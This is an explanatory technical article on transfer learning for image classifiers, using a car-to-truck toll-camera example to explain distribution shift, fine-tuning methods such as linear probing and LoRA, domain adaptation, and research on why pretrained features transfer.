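# Reusing a trained classifier on a related task, and why it may fail in an untested context

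## What does it mean to reuse a trained classifier?

Transfer learning means using a machine-learning model trained on one task to build a better or cheaper model for another. For example, a neural network that recognizes cars in photographs can be the starting point for one that recognizes trucks. Developers do this because labelled photographs cost money, training takes time, and a network that recognizes cars has presumably learned something that helps with trucks. The network they start from is called a pretrained network. The data and task it learned from are called the source, and the new data and task are called the target.

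People also reuse networks without thinking of it as transfer. For example, an operator whose network recognizes trucks on one road might copy it to a camera on another, assuming the roads are similar, and never count its mistakes there. This kind of reuse involves the same software as deliberate transfer, and sometimes the same network, so we need some terms to tell them apart, starting with "classifier".

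### The parts of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. For the car network, the list is "car" and "not a car". In this example, each picture shows one vehicle, photographed by day from a gantry over a motorway. The computer stores the picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each dot in each colour. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and sends the sums to the next layer, usually after a simple operation such as setting negative values to zero. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights.

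All the layers below the last make up the backbone. They turn the picture into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer, the head, turns the features into one score for each class. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, sets out the arithmetic for a small network of the 1970s, and the head of a modern classifier does nearly the same sum:

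score of class *i* = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … − *θ*ᵢ

Here the *x*'s are the features, the *w*'s are the weights for class *i*, and *θ*ᵢ is a constant. The network chooses the class with the largest score. Suppose the backbone produces only two features, with values 3 and 1, and the constants are zero. If the weights for "car" are 2 and −1, its score is 5. If those for "not a car" are 1 and 1, its score is 4, so the network answers "car". This head has no score for "truck", so whatever the backbone has learned about trucks, the network can only label one "not a car" or, wrongly, "car".

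The weights usually start as random numbers. Training runs labelled examples (pictures that a person has given the right label) through the network and shifts the weights a little whenever the scores are wrong. Bozinovski's network added the features of a misclassified pattern to the weights of the pattern's correct class. Modern networks use backpropagation, which calculates, for every weight in every layer, how changing that weight would change the error.

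A network can do well on its training pictures just by fitting their quirks, so developers keep some labelled pictures out of training and measure the share that the finished network labels correctly. This share is its accuracy on the held-out test set. With 1,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error from the random choice of pictures is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. Developers usually make the test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test pictures come from the same gantry as the training pictures, with the same daylight and mix of vehicles. The 95% is a good estimate of accuracy on more pictures of that kind, but the margin of error doesn't apply to pictures from anywhere else.

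### Early work

Researchers were reusing trained networks decades before today's large ones existed. Bozinovski claims that the idea began with a paper he and Ante Fulgosi published in 1976, which was in Croatian and long went unnoticed. In experiments in 1980 and 1981, he taught a small network the 26 letters as one computer terminal displayed them, on a 7-by-5 grid of dots, and then the letters of a second terminal. The network learned the second alphabet in 178 trials, compared with 395 for a network that started from nothing. Most of the letters were identical on both terminals, so the saving is not very surprising. In an earlier experiment, a network that had just learned E and F needed eight presentations to learn A and B, while a fresh one needed two. This is negative transfer, in which using the source makes the target classifier worse than not using it, though here the harm was to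 training time and not to accuracy. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* (1992), Pratt started new networks from the weights of others trained on related tasks. Copying the weights unchanged led to worse final scores than a random start. Shrinking the copied weights that were of little use to the target before training matched the random start's final scores and led to faster learning on six of seven tasks. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Caruana trained one network on several tasks at once, with a shared hidden layer and a separate output for each task, which is in effect one backbone with several heads. On simulated road images, adding eight side tasks, such as locating the edges of the road, cut the steering error by about 16% compared with the best network that learned steering alone.

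### Domain and task

In *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010), Pan and Yang specify how a target differs from a source by separating the domain from the task. A domain consists of the possible inputs (for the car network, every grid of dots of a given size) and how likely each one is, written P(X). A task consists of the possible labels and the rule that links inputs to labels, written P(Y|X), which is the probability that a label is right for a given input. Training approximates this rule from examples because it can't be observed directly. They define transfer learning as using knowledge from the source to improve learning of the target's rule when the domain, the task, or both differ. If neither differs, the problem is ordinary machine learning.

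Moving from cars to trucks can change the task alone or both the task and the domain. If the truck network will use the same gantry camera as the car network, only the task changes. The domain stays the same because the camera's pictures already included trucks, labeled "not a car". If the car pictures came from dealers' advertisements and the truck pictures will come from a gantry camera, both change.

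Pan and Yang also sort the cases by which data has labels. A new task requires at least some labelled target data, because the source labels don't mark which pictures show trucks. Where the task stays the same and only the domain changes, they assume the source has plenty of labels and the target has none. One of their examples is locating a person indoors from the strength of WiFi signals. Signal strength varies with the time and the device, so a model fitted in one period or on one device may be less accurate later or on another device.

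The definition's weak point is the word "related". Two domains count as related when their feature spaces have some relationship, explicit or implicit, which is too loose a criterion for a developer to judge beforehand whether cars are close enough to trucks. Pan and Yang list when to transfer among the main research issues and observe that most work up to then had assumed that source and target were related.

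### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between training and use in the probabilities of inputs and labels. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Suppose the truck network works well on its gantry by day.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs ("covariates" in statistics), P(x), while the correct label for any given input, described by P(y|x), stays the same. This happens if the operator leaves the truck network running after dark. The trucks should still be labeled as trucks, but the pictures now consist of headlights and glare, which were not in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also use the change from day to night as their example. They trace other covariate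 shifts to blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers expected, and cars built for American roads but imported to Britain.

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), without a change in what the members of each class look like, P(x|y). Few trucks run on Sundays, for example, but they look like the weekday ones. This shift matters most for ambiguous pictures. A blurred shape might be three times as common among trucks as among other vehicles. On a weekday, when half the traffic is trucks, the odds that the shape is a truck are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. On a Sunday, when one vehicle in ten is a truck, the odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A network trained on weekday pictures will still classify such shapes as trucks, and on Sundays it will be wrong about them three times out of four.

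In concept shift, the correct label for an input, P(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same. Suppose the toll authority decides that pickups, which used to pay the car toll, must now pay the truck toll. The traffic looks the same as it did the day before, so no one could tell from the pictures, without new labels, that the network has begun to make mistakes.

The three kinds of shift overlap more than their formulas suggest. In the Sunday calculation, the probability of "truck" given the picture also changed, which is why Pan and Yang's scheme counts very unbalanced classes as a change of task. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time when the picture fully determines the label. Usage also varies. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift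 with the arrival of a new class, which is a harder problem than a change in frequencies because the head has no score for that class. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania treat shifts over time, between environments and between groups as a largely separate classification. We can know that the pictures come from a new road or a new year without knowing which of the probabilities has changed.

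### Known differences and assumed sameness

Any of these shifts may do a lot of harm or very little. How people can respond depends on whether they knew about the shift and whether they measured its effect.

In intended transfer, the developers know that the target differs from the source. They usually collect labelled target pictures to retrain the network, and keep some of them back to test it. For example, if developers retrain a car network to classify trucks and the car training doesn't help enough, they can see this in the truck test before anyone relies on the network.

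In the other case, the operator believes that nothing relevant has changed. They use the truck network on a second motorway without changing its weights, and pay nobody to label pictures from there because it seems unnecessary. Hodge and colleagues use the usual name for this belief, the "closed-world assumption", which holds that training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution. The accuracy on the held-out test set cannot support this assumption, because every picture in that set came from the first motorway. The network could make twice as many mistakes on the second motorway, and the operator would still report the old accuracy.

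The context may differ between the two places. Context means the conditions under which the inputs arise and people use the outputs, including place, camera, population, time and purpose. Purpose is the easiest of these to overlook. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot and a delivery robot that encounter different distributions of data in the same hospital building. A context is untested if nobody has measured the network's errors on labelled examples from it.

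The same reuse can be of either kind. Suppose two companies each use the truck network on the second motorway. Engineers at the first company know that the cameras there hang lower, so they photograph 500 vehicles, label them by hand, count the network's mistakes and then decide whether to retrain it. The second company installs the network without testing it there. Without retraining, the network would produce the same scores and mistakes for both companies if given the same traffic, but the second company would have only a count of mistakes from another road. An outsider couldn't tell from the weights or the pictures which company had tested the network.

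Knowing whether two contexts differ is also separate from testing the classifier in the new one. Someone who imports an American car to Britain knows that the roads differ but may still test nothing. In Pan and Yang's setting with no target labels, the difference is known, but nobody can count the errors until somebody labels some target data. A cautious operator may believe that two roads are alike and test anyway. Testing gives more protection than knowledge, but only for the context that supplied the test pictures. The truck network passed its test over the first motorway in daytime, so the same motorway at night is still an untested context.

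Pratt tried both approaches on the same data. One of the seven tasks was to diagnose heart disease in Swiss patients with a network trained on Hungarian patients, and another was to recognise vowels spoken by men with a network trained on vowels spoken by women. Source networks used unchanged on the target task scored "significantly and substantially worse" than networks trained from random weights on target examples. Pratt could measure this difference because the target data had labels. A Swiss clinic that installed the Hungarian network without testing it on labelled Swiss patients would have had only its test score on Hungarian patients to judge it by.

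## How is a car classifier turned into a truck classifier?

Suppose the toll operator now wants to sort trucks into five types: pickups, box trucks, tippers, tankers and articulated lorries. The developers have 1,000 labelled gantry pictures, 200 of each type. This is intended transfer, so they replace the head, retrain as much of the backbone as their labels allow, and test the result.

### Preparing the network and the pictures

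The developers first choose a checkpoint, a file of a network's weights saved at some point in training. They could use the car network's checkpoint or one from a more general network trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The car network was trained on images from the same gantry camera, while the ImageNet network was trained on a much wider range of objects, including several kinds of truck. It's hard to know in advance which of these advantages matters more, but trying both checkpoints takes little work. Starting from random weights is rarely better. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), fine-tuning a pretrained network beat training from random weights in 189 of 192 comparisons.

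We assume both candidates are ResNet-50s, which are convolutional networks with 50 layers. Most of these layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, so they respond to a pattern wherever it occurs.

The truck pictures must go through the same preparation as the pictures the backbone learned from, because the backbone's weights fit inputs of a particular size and scale. For a ResNet-50 from ImageNet, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, resize each picture until its shorter side is 232 pixels, adjust the brightness values, and cut out a square of 224 by 224. To adjust the brightness, they subtract ImageNet's average for each colour and divide by the standard deviation. For red, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a red value of 0.6 becomes about 0.5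 and a value of 0 becomes about −2.1. If the developers forget this step, the software still returns labels, but more of them are likely to be wrong.

Cropping a picture to a central square can cut off part of a long vehicle. A picture of 640 by 320 pixels shrinks to 464 by 232, and a central square of 224 keeps less than half of its width. If the trailer that distinguishes an articulated lorry lies outside the square, more training will not help, because the trailer is missing from the input. The developers could instead shrink the whole picture to fit the square and fill the empty space with a plain border.

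Picture size also affects accuracy. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested a small ConvNeXt, a newer kind of convolutional network, on pictures of two sizes. It labelled 87.3% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly at 256 by 256 pixels but only 83.0% at 512 by 512, although the larger pictures contain more detail. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, its accuracy fell from 44.5% to 27.1% with the same increase in size. A camera with an infrared channel requires a change to the network itself, because the first layer has weights for only three colours. For satellite pictures with a fourth channel, Siméoni and colleagues set that channel's weights to the average of the other three channels' weights.

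### Replacing the head

Next, the developers replace the car head with one for trucks. The backbone of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so a head for five truck types has 5 × 2,048 weights and 5 constants, or 10,245 numbers. (From here on, "weights" includes the constants.) Davila and colleagues report 25,557,032 weights for the whole network with ImageNet's 1,000-class head. Subtracting that head's 2,049,000 weights leaves 23,508,032 in the backbone, about 2,300 times as many as in the truck head.

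Because the new weights start as random numbers, the network's answers are at first little better than guesses, however good the features are. The head assigns every picture to one of its five types, so if buses and cars will also pass under the gantry, the developers need a sixth class for them or a way to filter them out.

The usual procedure is to delete the old head, but Shermin, Teng and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Transfer Learning with ImageNet Trained Classification Layer*, kept it and put the new layers on top, using ImageNet's 1,000 class scores as features. With one additional layer between the old head and the new one, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, identified 70.9% of pictures in a collection of 200 bird species, compared with 62.3% for the usual procedure. Some of this gain probably came from the additional layer, but they found that keeping the old head also helped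 without that layer. The operator's car head has only two scores, so keeping it would provide far fewer features.

### Deciding which weights learn

Linear probing takes the least compute, because it freezes the backbone and trains only the 10,245 weights in the head. A frozen backbone always gives the same features for the same input, so the developers can run each picture through it once, store the features, and train the head on them very quickly. The backbone also still fits the old car head, so one pass through it can serve both tasks, as in Caruana's networks with several outputs. But the head can only compute weighted sums of the features, so if no weighted sum separates tippers from tankers, more training of the head won't help.

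Full fine-tuning trains all 23.5 million weights, starting from their pretrained values. The backbone can then develop new features for trucks, but it can also lose useful old ones (catastrophic forgetting) or fit the quirks of a few hundred pictures. The car head no longer matches the changed features, so the operator has to store and run two complete networks to classify both cars and trucks.

Partial fine-tuning freezes the layers nearest the picture and trains the ones above them. Shermin and colleagues unfroze AlexNet step by step from the top. On the birds, accuracy was 66.3% when they trained only the old head and the new layers, 70.9% when they trained everything from the third convolutional layer upwards, and 69.2% when they trained all layers. They found a similar pattern in VGG-16, a deeper network. The 1.7-point drop from also training the first two layers is small, though, and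 could be partly chance, since the test set had about 2,950 pictures of birds.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes another approach: it can change layers anywhere in the network but restricts the form of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models so large that storing a retrained copy for every task was impractical. A layer's weights form a rectangular grid, or matrix, *W*. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in it independently. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

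adapted layer = *W* + *BA*

A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. At rank 8, *A* has 8 rows and 768 columns, and *B* has 768 rows and 8 columns. Each contains 6,144 numbers, so training adjusts 12,288, about 2% of the original count. An input goes through *W* as before. It also goes through *A*, which reduces its 768 numbers to 8, and then through *B*, which expands the 8 back to 768. The layer adds the two results. The adaptation can therefore depend on only eight weighted sums of the inputs. If these are too few for a very different task, the developers can raise the rank.

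*B* starts at zero, so *BA* is zero when training begins and the backbone behaves as it did before. (The method also multiplies *BA* by a constant, with much the same effect as changing the size of the training steps.) After training, the developers can add *BA* to *W* and store the result as an ordinary layer, so the adapted network runs as fast as the original. They can also keep *BA* in a separate file and subtract it to get the old network back. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A ResNet-50 is small enough that storage hardly matters, but training fewer weights may still reduce the risk of fitting quirks of the training data.

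Davila and colleagues compared these options on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, after adapting LoRA to convolutional layers. The table shows the percentage of test pictures the network labelled correctly on seven of their nine datasets.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Linear probing | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2020 (skin lesions) | 900 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 78.9 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 2,040 | 82.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
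| DTD (textures) | 3,760 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 6,667 | 33.6 | 54.8 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 50,000 | 81.0 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73,257 | 44.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

The number of labels explains part of this pattern. With 5,000 training pictures or fewer, LoRA was slightly ahead of full fine-tuning, and linear probing was never more than 3.5 points behind the best of the three. Some of these gaps are uncertain; on ISIC2020, for example, LoRA's lead over linear probing was only 13 of 379 test pictures. How well the old features fit the new classes seems to matter more than the number of labels. STL-10 and FGVC-Aircraft have similar numbers of training pictures, yet full fine-tuning gained half a point over linear probing on STL-10 and 25 points on FGVC-Aircraft.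 STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet, so the backbone may already have learned from some of them, whereas ImageNet's labels barely distinguish one aircraft from another.

Linear probing is a sensible first attempt for the trucks, and it may be the only method worth trying if there are just a few dozen labels per type. With hundreds per type, the developers should also test whether LoRA or partial fine-tuning helps. Full fine-tuning becomes safer with thousands of labels. Some developers train the head alone before unfreezing the backbone, so that errors from a randomly initialized head don't distort good features.

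### Training and selection

Backpropagation gives each weight a gradient, the rate at which the error would change with that weight. In the simplest version of training, each step then applies this rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Shermin and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.005 for the pretrained layers and ten times higher for the layers they added. With a gradient of 0.2, a pretrained weight would move by 0.001 and a new one by 0.01. The new weights start at random values and need to change a lot, while large steps in the pretrained layers could erase their useful features. They also cut the rate to a tenth of its value after every ten epochs, or passes through the training pictures.

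The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. The network converts its five scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the error for a picture is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct type. If an untrained head gives each type a probability of 20%, the error is 1.61. When the probability of the correct type rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.11.

The error on the training pictures can keep falling long after the network has begun to fit details peculiar to those pictures, so the developers need other pictures to decide when to stop. They might train on 600 of their 1,000 trucks, keep 200 as a validation set and reserve 200 for the final test. Davila and colleagues trained with their own method for at most 30 epochs and stopped earlier after three epochs without improvement. The developers also use the validation set to choose between checkpoints, learning rates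 and sets of layers to train.

They shouldn't make any of these choices on the test set, because the best score from many attempts is usually partly luck. Davila and colleagues propose BioTune, a search method that tries combinations of frozen layers and learning rates on validation pictures. It reached 64.4% on the aircraft, compared with 58.7% for full fine-tuning. But they evaluated BioTune's five best combinations and reported the highest accuracy, an advantage the other methods didn't have. Some of the 5.7-point difference may come from this advantage.

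### Adapting to pictures without labels

Sometimes developers have no labelled pictures from the place where they will use the network. For example, they might have thousands of labelled pictures from truck dealers' advertisements (the source) but only unlabelled ones from the gantry (the target). Domain adaptation uses the unlabelled target pictures to make a network trained on the source more accurate on the target.

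Gebru, Hoffman and Li (2017), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild*, attempted this with cars. They used 71,030 pictures of 170 car types, which can be as specific as a Chrysler PT Cruiser built between 2006 and 2009. The pictures came from sales websites and Google Street View. Cars in the website pictures take up 146,848 pixels on average and are usually in full view, while those in the Street View pictures average 9,117 pixels and are often blurred or partly hidden.

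A network trained on website pictures named the right type for 73.9% of other website pictures but only 8.5% of street pictures. Training on labelled street pictures raised accuracy on street pictures to only 18.9%, and training on both sources raised it to 27.9%. The change of source therefore explains only part of the fall, because the street pictures were also harder to classify. Accuracy fell less when the labels were coarser. With only ten body types, such as sedan or minivan, it went from 92.0% to 59.7%.

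Their method uses attributes that different car types share. There may be few pictures of a particular Honda sedan model but many of Hondas and sedans in general. They therefore added heads for make, model and body type to the same backbone, and trained them together with the head for the 170 types.

These heads can contradict one another, for example when the type head favours a Honda and the make head a Ford. To discourage this, Gebru and colleagues averaged the type scores within each make and converted the averages into probabilities, *p̂*. They compared these with the make head's probabilities, *p*, and added the difference to the training error:

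penalty = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*p̂*) + ½ Σ *p̂* ln(*p̂*/*p*)

Suppose there are only two makes. If the make head gives Honda a probability of 40% while the type scores imply 70%, the penalty is about 0.19. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The penalties for model and body type have the same form.

The adaptation came from an earlier technique called domain confusion. An additional classifier learns to tell from the features whether a picture comes from a website or the street, while the backbone learns to produce features that make this impossible. The technique needs no car labels for the street pictures, because the developers already know where each picture came from.

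Without street labels, the ordinary network scored 9.3% on the street pictures in this experiment. The attribute heads raised this to 10.8%, and the penalty for disagreement raised it to 14.4%. Domain confusion alone gave 15.0%, and everything together gave 19.1%, about the same as the 18.9% from training on street labels alone. The two experiments probably weren't identical, though, because the ordinary network scored 8.5% in the other one.

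In another experiment, they added street labels for the 85 types that had the most street labels and tested the network on the other 85. An ordinary network reached only 4.1% accuracy on those, apparently because it had overfitted to the types with street labels. The full method, with a further term that carries over similarities between types, reached 19.1%. The truck developers could have the same problem if they labelled gantry pictures of pickups and box trucks but none of tankers.

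Adaptation roughly doubled the accuracy in the experiment without street labels, but the network still misclassified about four in five cars. Its backbone was a variant of AlexNet, so a current backbone would probably do better.

### Classifying with a phrase

An image-text network can recognize trucks without the developers supplying any labelled pictures. Its image encoder, which serves as the backbone, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024). Training moved the lists for a picture and its own caption closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further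 apart.

To use such a network, the developers write a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a car" and "a photo of a truck". The text encoder turns each phrase into a list *t*, and the image encoder turns the picture into a list *v*. In the smallest network of *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), each list has 768 numbers. The program then calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction:

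similarity = (*v*₁*t*₁ + *v*₂*t*₂ + …) / (length of *v* × length of *t*)

Suppose each list had only two numbers: (0.8, 0.6) for the picture, (1, 0) for the car phrase and (0.6, 0.8) for the truck phrase. As vectors, all three have length 1. The similarity is 0.80 for "car" and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for "truck", so the answer is "truck".

This is almost the same sum as in an ordinary head, except that the phrase's list replaces the trained weights. Adding a class takes only another phrase. However, accuracy depends on the wording, and *CoDoL* (2025) notes that finding good wording takes time and expertise. CoOp instead learns the numbers that stand for the words around the class name, but it needs labelled pictures.

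Phrases can be surprisingly accurate. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, used them to test Google DeepMind's successor to this kind of network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A version about the same size as one of the original CLIP networks scored 78.2%, compared with CLIP's 68.3%, and the largest version scored 85.0%. With ten labelled pictures per class instead of phrases, the same two versions scored 72.1% and 82.5%. Phrases were therefore more accurate than ten labels per class, at least for classes that people often name in captions. "A photo of a tanker truck" may work well for the same reason. A legal category such as "vehicle over 3.5 tonnes with three axles" probably won't, and the developers would still need labelled gantry pictures to find out.

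### Current backbones

Researchers still test new methods on ResNet-50, as Davila and colleagues did in 2026, but the leading general-purpose backbones are now mostly vision transformers. These cut a picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, represent each square as a list of numbers, and combine information from all the squares in attention layers. One of them, SigLIP 2, has image encoders with between 86 million and about 1 billion weights, which learned from a collection of 10 billion web pictures with accompanying texts. Tschannen and colleagues trained it by pairing every picture in a batch of about 32,000 with every text in that batch, which gives about a billion pairs, and the network learned to classify each pair as a match or a mismatch.

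Meta's DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion pictures without labels or captions. During training, one copy of the network receives both small pieces and larger views of a picture, while another receives only the larger views. The first copy learns to produce features that match the second's and to fill in the features of hidden squares. Siméoni and colleagues trained a network of 6.7 billion weights this way, then used it to train smaller ones with 21 million to 840 million weights.

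They also compared frozen backbones by training a linear head on each. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, DINOv3 scored 95.0%, while SigLIP 2 and Meta's image-text network Perception Encoder both scored 96.5%. On iNaturalist 2021, which covers plant and animal species, DINOv3 led with 89.8%, against 87.0% for Perception Encoder and 82.7% for SigLIP 2. DINOv3 was weaker where lettering and symbols matter, scoring 87.5% on traffic signs against 94.8% for Perception Encoder. If the developers wanted to sort tankers by their hazard plates, an image-text backbone would be the better first choice.

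The adaptation methods have changed less than the backbones. Siméoni and colleagues mostly keep DINOv3 frozen, even for tasks harder than classification. To locate objects in pictures, they trained 100 million weights on top of it and scored 65.6 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 65.4 for the best fine-tuned rival they list. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) uses both LoRA and full fine-tuning to find manipulated areas in photographs, with LoRA applied to three sets of weights in each attention layer. In the 86-million-weight version of DINOv3, each set is a 768-by-768 matrix, so adapting all three at rank 8 in its twelve attention layers would mean training 442,368 weights, about 0.5% of the backbone.

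## Why do features learned for one task help with another?

Every method for turning a car classifier into a truck classifier relies on the old features being somewhat useful for the new task. This seems likely for cars and trucks, since both have wheels, windows and straight edges. But a developer can't tell from this resemblance which layers are worth keeping or how much accuracy they will add. Researchers have measured both, at first with networks pretrained on ImageNet.

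### Copying layers from one network to another

When people train networks on photographs, the first layer nearly always learns filters that respond to edges at a particular angle or to blobs of colour. The last layer can't be as general, because each of its outputs stands for one class. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) investigated where between these layers features stop being general. They counted features as general to the extent that a network could use them for a task other than the one they were learned on.

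"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. It then copied the first *n* layers of the A network, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained the new layers on B. It repeated this for every *n* from 1 to 7, and with A and B swapped. A network trained from scratch on one set labelled 62.5% of that set's test pictures correctly. If the network with copied layers did as well, the copied features were general enough for B.

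But a lower score could come either from copied features that are too specialized to A's classes or from the damage done by cutting a trained network in two. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first *n* layers of the B network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B again. The control's features already suit task B, so any loss must come from the cut.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and further with four to seven. The control also lost accuracy in the middle layers, most at layers 4 and 5, but lost little at layers 6 and 7. So most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 came from splitting the network between copied and new layers. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this loss to co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers learn together to depend on each other's details, and new upper layers can't relearn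 the match while the lower ones stay frozen. At layers 6 and 7, the loss came mainly from features that had become specialized for A.

Both losses disappeared when the copied layers could keep learning. The fine-tuned control matched the original B network, and the fine-tuned transfer network beat it by an average of 1.6 percentage points across one to seven copied layers, and 2.1 points across five or more. The gain was surprising because B had plenty of labelled pictures of its own. Longer training doesn't explain it, because the transfer networks also beat the fine-tuned control, which trained for just as long, by 1.4 points. The experiment was repeated only a few times at each layer, since a single network took nine and a half days to train, but the gain appeared at every depth.

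Random halves of ImageNet are similar. Its 13 kinds of cat, for example, end up about evenly divided between them. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 classes of natural things in the other. Copying and freezing seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. Features learned from the dissimilar set were still better than untrained ones, since random weights in the first three or more layers reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

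Cars and trucks both belong to the man-made half, so the truck developers can expect a loss nearer the lower figure if they freeze everything below the head. The experiment also supports the usual practice of partial fine-tuning from the top layers down. Freezing only the layers up to the middle can still hurt performance, because the boundary between frozen and retrained layers may separate layers that depend on each other.

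### Why the old weights are a good starting point

The copying experiment doesn't explain why fine-tuned networks beat networks that started from random weights. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, studied the training steps to find out why. In a ResNet-50 with random weights, the error changed sharply and erratically along the direction of each step, so a step could easily go wrong. With ImageNet weights, the error changed smoothly. This is partly because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's weights as it works down from the head. The gradient grew quickly with random weights but stayed about the same size with pretrained weights.

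Fine-tuned networks also stayed close to their ImageNet weights, even when their target datasets had little in common. They settled in flat regions, where a small change in the weights hardly affected the error, while networks trained from random weights settled where a small change affected it more. Other researchers have linked flat regions to better accuracy on new pictures, so this may be why pretraining helps, though Liu and colleagues show only that the flatness and the benefit occur together.

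They also argue that the less the weights have to move, the better the result. Their measurements fit this only roughly. The weights moved 1.22 units for Caltech-101, a collection of common objects, 2.38 for a set of bird species and 3.70 for the car models in Stanford Cars. The test errors were 4.6%, 21.0% and 14.0%, so the cars needed the largest change but had a lower error than the birds.

For a simplified network with two layers and a very large number of hidden units, Liu and colleagues derived a limit on this movement:

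distance moved ≤ √(*r*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*r*) + small terms, where *r* = *y* − *ŷ*

Here *y* is the list of correct target labels, written as numbers, and *ŷ* is the list of labels the source task's rule gives for the same pictures. The remainder *r* is the part of *y* that the source rule doesn't account for, and *H* measures how similar the target pictures are to one another. If the source rule already gives the right labels, *r* is zero and the weights barely need to change. If the rule gives no information about the labels, *ŷ* is zero, *r* equals *y*, and training on the source task has saved no work.

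Because *ŷ* depends on the source's labels as well as its pictures, similar pictures alone aren't enough. Liu and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to name the objects in Caltech-101 pictures and another to name the colour of the upper part of each picture, then fine-tuned both on webcam pictures of objects. The object network did much better than one trained from random weights, but the colour network did no better. Similar labels aren't enough either. For a small network learning to read 600 pictures of house numbers, pretraining on handwritten digits helped a great deal, but ten classes of clothing barely helped.

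This is a reason not to use the car network as the toll operator's checkpoint. The network was trained on pictures from the right camera, but predicting its labels may never have required features that distinguish a tipper from a tanker.

The last checkpoint from a training run isn't always the best one to reuse. Liu and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on pictures of food and fine-tuned copies from different epochs on the birds. As food training continued, accuracy on food kept rising, but accuracy on birds rose at first and then declined. They suggest that the network first learns features useful for many kinds of picture and later learns details peculiar to food, including noise.

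### The choice of ImageNet network

By 2018, developers could choose from many ImageNet networks, and most assumed that the one with the best ImageNet score would also be best for their own task. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* tested this with 16 networks, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%, and 12 target datasets. It converted each accuracy *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average target accuracy was 0.99 when a linear classifier was trained on frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Fine-tuning beat the linear classifier in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset.

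The 0.99 correlation depended on the researchers training all 16 networks themselves with the same settings. When they used public checkpoints instead, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. The public networks differed in their training settings, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of every answer. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Yet for frozen features, the gap between the usual settings and the best ones was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks. The settings mattered much less after fine-tuning. A developer who plans to train only a new head therefore can't choose a downloaded checkpoint by its ImageNet score alone.

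Pretraining barely helped on two of the 12 datasets. On Stanford Cars, the best network, Inception v4, scored 92.7% when it started from random weights and 93.3% when it started from ImageNet weights, a gain of about 48 of the 8,041 test pictures. On aircraft models, the scores were 88.8% and 89.0%. ImageNet has 12,455 car pictures, more than the 8,144 training pictures in Stanford Cars, but it sorts them into only ten classes, such as "sports car", so a network can do well on it without learning to tell one model year from the next. The colour experiment supports this explanation, because its pictures were also suitable but its labels marked the wrong distinctions.

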